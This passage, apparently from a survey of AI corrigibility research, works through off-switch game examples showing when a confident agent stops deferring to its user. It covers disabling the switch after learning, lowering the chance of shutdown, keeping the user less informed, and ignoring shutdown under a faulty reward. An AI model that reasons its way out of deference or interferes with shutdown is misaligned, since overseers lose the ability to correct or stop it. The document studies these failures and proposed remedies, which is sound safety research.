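The agent at 95% expects 9 from going ahead but 8.5 from deferring to the user, even though asking is free. This is consistent with Good's theorem because, as Neth (2025) explains in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, an agent that defers gets information but also gives up the choice. If the agent could hear the user's answer and then decide for itself, it would still expect 9, because a "stop" would lower its confidence only to 68% and it would go ahead anyway.

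In Neth's example, an assistant may book a hotel for a customer. It thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5 if her answers are always right. Asking stops being better if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, because the assistant mishears her or she misjudges what she wants. If the error rate is above zero, a sufficiently confident assistant will stop asking.

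This weakens the main reason for making an agent unsure about what people want. Such an agent was supposed to always defer, so designers wouldn't have to write down everything people want, which they don't know how to do. But once people's answers can mislead the agent, whether it defers depends on its prior beliefs about what people want, and Neth argues that these are presumably just as hard to specify. He adds that an agent with limited computation can't be certain it will update by Bayes' rule, so it may not even value listening to people.

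### When the agent and the user see different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the user knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the user and the agent each see only part of the situation. Both still receive the same payoff, and the user is perfectly rational.

In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the agent knows which of the two systems its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

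| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user has to decide based only on which system she has. On the old system the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on the new one it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The user then knows that any code she is asked about is new, and she agrees only if she has the new system. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The agent acts without asking her half the time, even though they have the same goal and she reasons perfectly.

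Here, whether the agent asks gives the user one bit of information about the code. If the agent could tell her the code, it could ask every time, and they would average (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it knows. It never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows.

Between these extremes, better information can make the agent defer more or less. In one variant, the user can't at first tell two old systems apart, and the agent's best plan is to always ask, which averages 1. Once she can tell them apart, the best plan is to ask about only one of two types of code, which averages 4/3. She can now block the single most damaging combination, but only if being asked always means that the code is the type that causes it.

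In another variant, the agent fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. At first it can tell only whether there are few bugs or more than a few, and it asks only when there are few. After an upgrade it can distinguish between few, some and many, and it asks unless there are many. The better-informed agent asks twice as often, because it can now identify the cases where an expert would be right to refuse. The average payoff rises from 5/3 to 11/6.

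### How a short message can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues also state that giving the agent a limited way to send messages can make it defer less. In the example in their proof, the agent would do equally well by always asking, but in a similar example it does strictly better by deferring less. Suppose the agent has one of three programs, the user has one of four computers, and all combinations are equally likely.

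| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Computer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program X | +3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Program Y | −10 | +3 | −10 | +3 |
| Program Z | −2 | −2 | +3 | +3 |

If the agent can't add any words to its question, its best plan is always to ask. The user agrees only on computer 4, which gives an average of 0.75. If the agent can add one of two words, its best plan is to use one word for X and the other for Y, and to run Z without asking, which gives an average of 1.17. If it also asked about Z, it would have to reuse a word, which would make that word less informative and lower the average to 1.08. With a third word, it could name every program and would go back to always asking, for an average of 1.5.

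These plans assume that the user works out what a question implies. Garber and colleagues show that if she doesn't, giving her more information can lower the payoff. She may refuse an action that is usually bad on her computer, without realising that the agent asks only when the action is good. An agent could then have an incentive to keep her less informed.

An agent in these games skips a question because doing so raises the payoff it shares with the user. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem, because the payoff may not capture everything the user cares about. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The games last one round, and asking carries no penalty. If each question lowered the payoff by more than 3, even the agent at 60% confidence would stop asking a user who errs 10% of the time.

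### A prior that leaves out the truth

So far the agent has always given the user's true preferences some probability, but a faulty agent may give them none. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers an agent whose reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the user, with even odds, and a safe one is worth 1. An agent with the error values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the user says.

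The faulty agent does 50 points of damage in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the user's average is negative whatever she does. A shutdown command doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey. When Carey hard-coded obedience to the command, the user could average 0.9, but only if the agent couldn't avoid the situation where she could give it. He argues that shutdown should depend on one small, verified piece of code, because a shutdown button is for cases where everything else has failed.

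*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) studies milder errors. An agent whose model omits something the user cares about obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more. The paper therefore recommends giving the agent a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

### Learning first and acting later

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the agent in their game can learn what the user wants only from her decision about the switch. An agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the original example, this plan would yield 6 if the agent could learn the action's value for certain by watching the user, compared with 5 for deferring to a user who errs 10% of the time.

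The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, made this argument against the approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley and called it the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once the agent has learned all it can from people, it has no more reason to defer to them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about which colour that is. This AI has a reason to ask people about colours, but no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips.

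One reply, in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, is that an agent with the right prior would be "aligned but not corrigible", meaning it would do what people wanted but also prevent them from shutting it down. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which such an agent shuts down when an attentive person would want it to, including that it knows what that person has observed. Extra information can therefore make the agent's behaviour safer even if it stops asking. But an agent that is 95% sure ignores the off switch whether it is right or wrong to be that sure, so people can't tell which from whether it defers.

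### Deference that doesn't depend on knowledge

An agent that has stopped deferring may also have a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can change the chance that someone presses the button. Under the theorem's conditions, such an agent lowers that chance if it expects to do more good by running and raises it if it expects to do more good by shutting down. For example, an agent that expects 9 more points from running than from shutting down would gain 0.9 points by cutting the chance of shutdown from 20% to 10%.

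*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's own proposal, in which designers would give the agent incomplete preferences so that it is neutral between running for a shorter and a longer time. The proposal doesn't rely on uncertainty, so becoming more confident would give the agent no reason to resist shutdown.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a separate objective that outweighs the task. The agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off, multiplied by a large weight. Further objectives, also weighted above the task, reward it for keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible changes. In the example with 95% confidence, a deference weight of 10 would raise the value of waiting from 8.5 to 18.5 and lower the value of acting from 9 to −1. Nayebi proves that with suitable weights the agent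 waits regardless of what it and the user each know, even if the user makes mistakes.

The agent then asks even when the answer isn't worth having, which loses half a point in this example. In the file-deletion game, always asking without sending a message would average 1 instead of 1.75, but Nayebi's agent can send truthful messages, so it could name the code and reach 2. Always asking would also take up a lot of the user's time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats when to use limited human oversight as a separate problem from learning what people want.

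Obedience doesn't guarantee a good result either. Nayebi proves that an agent can be fully correctable and still do harm on average. He guarantees a net benefit only if the user stops the agent whenever she expects shutting it down to be better. If the agent learns its objectives from data, the chance of a violation stays small as long as the errors in those objectives are small. But he proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent will remain correctable after an attacker has modified it.
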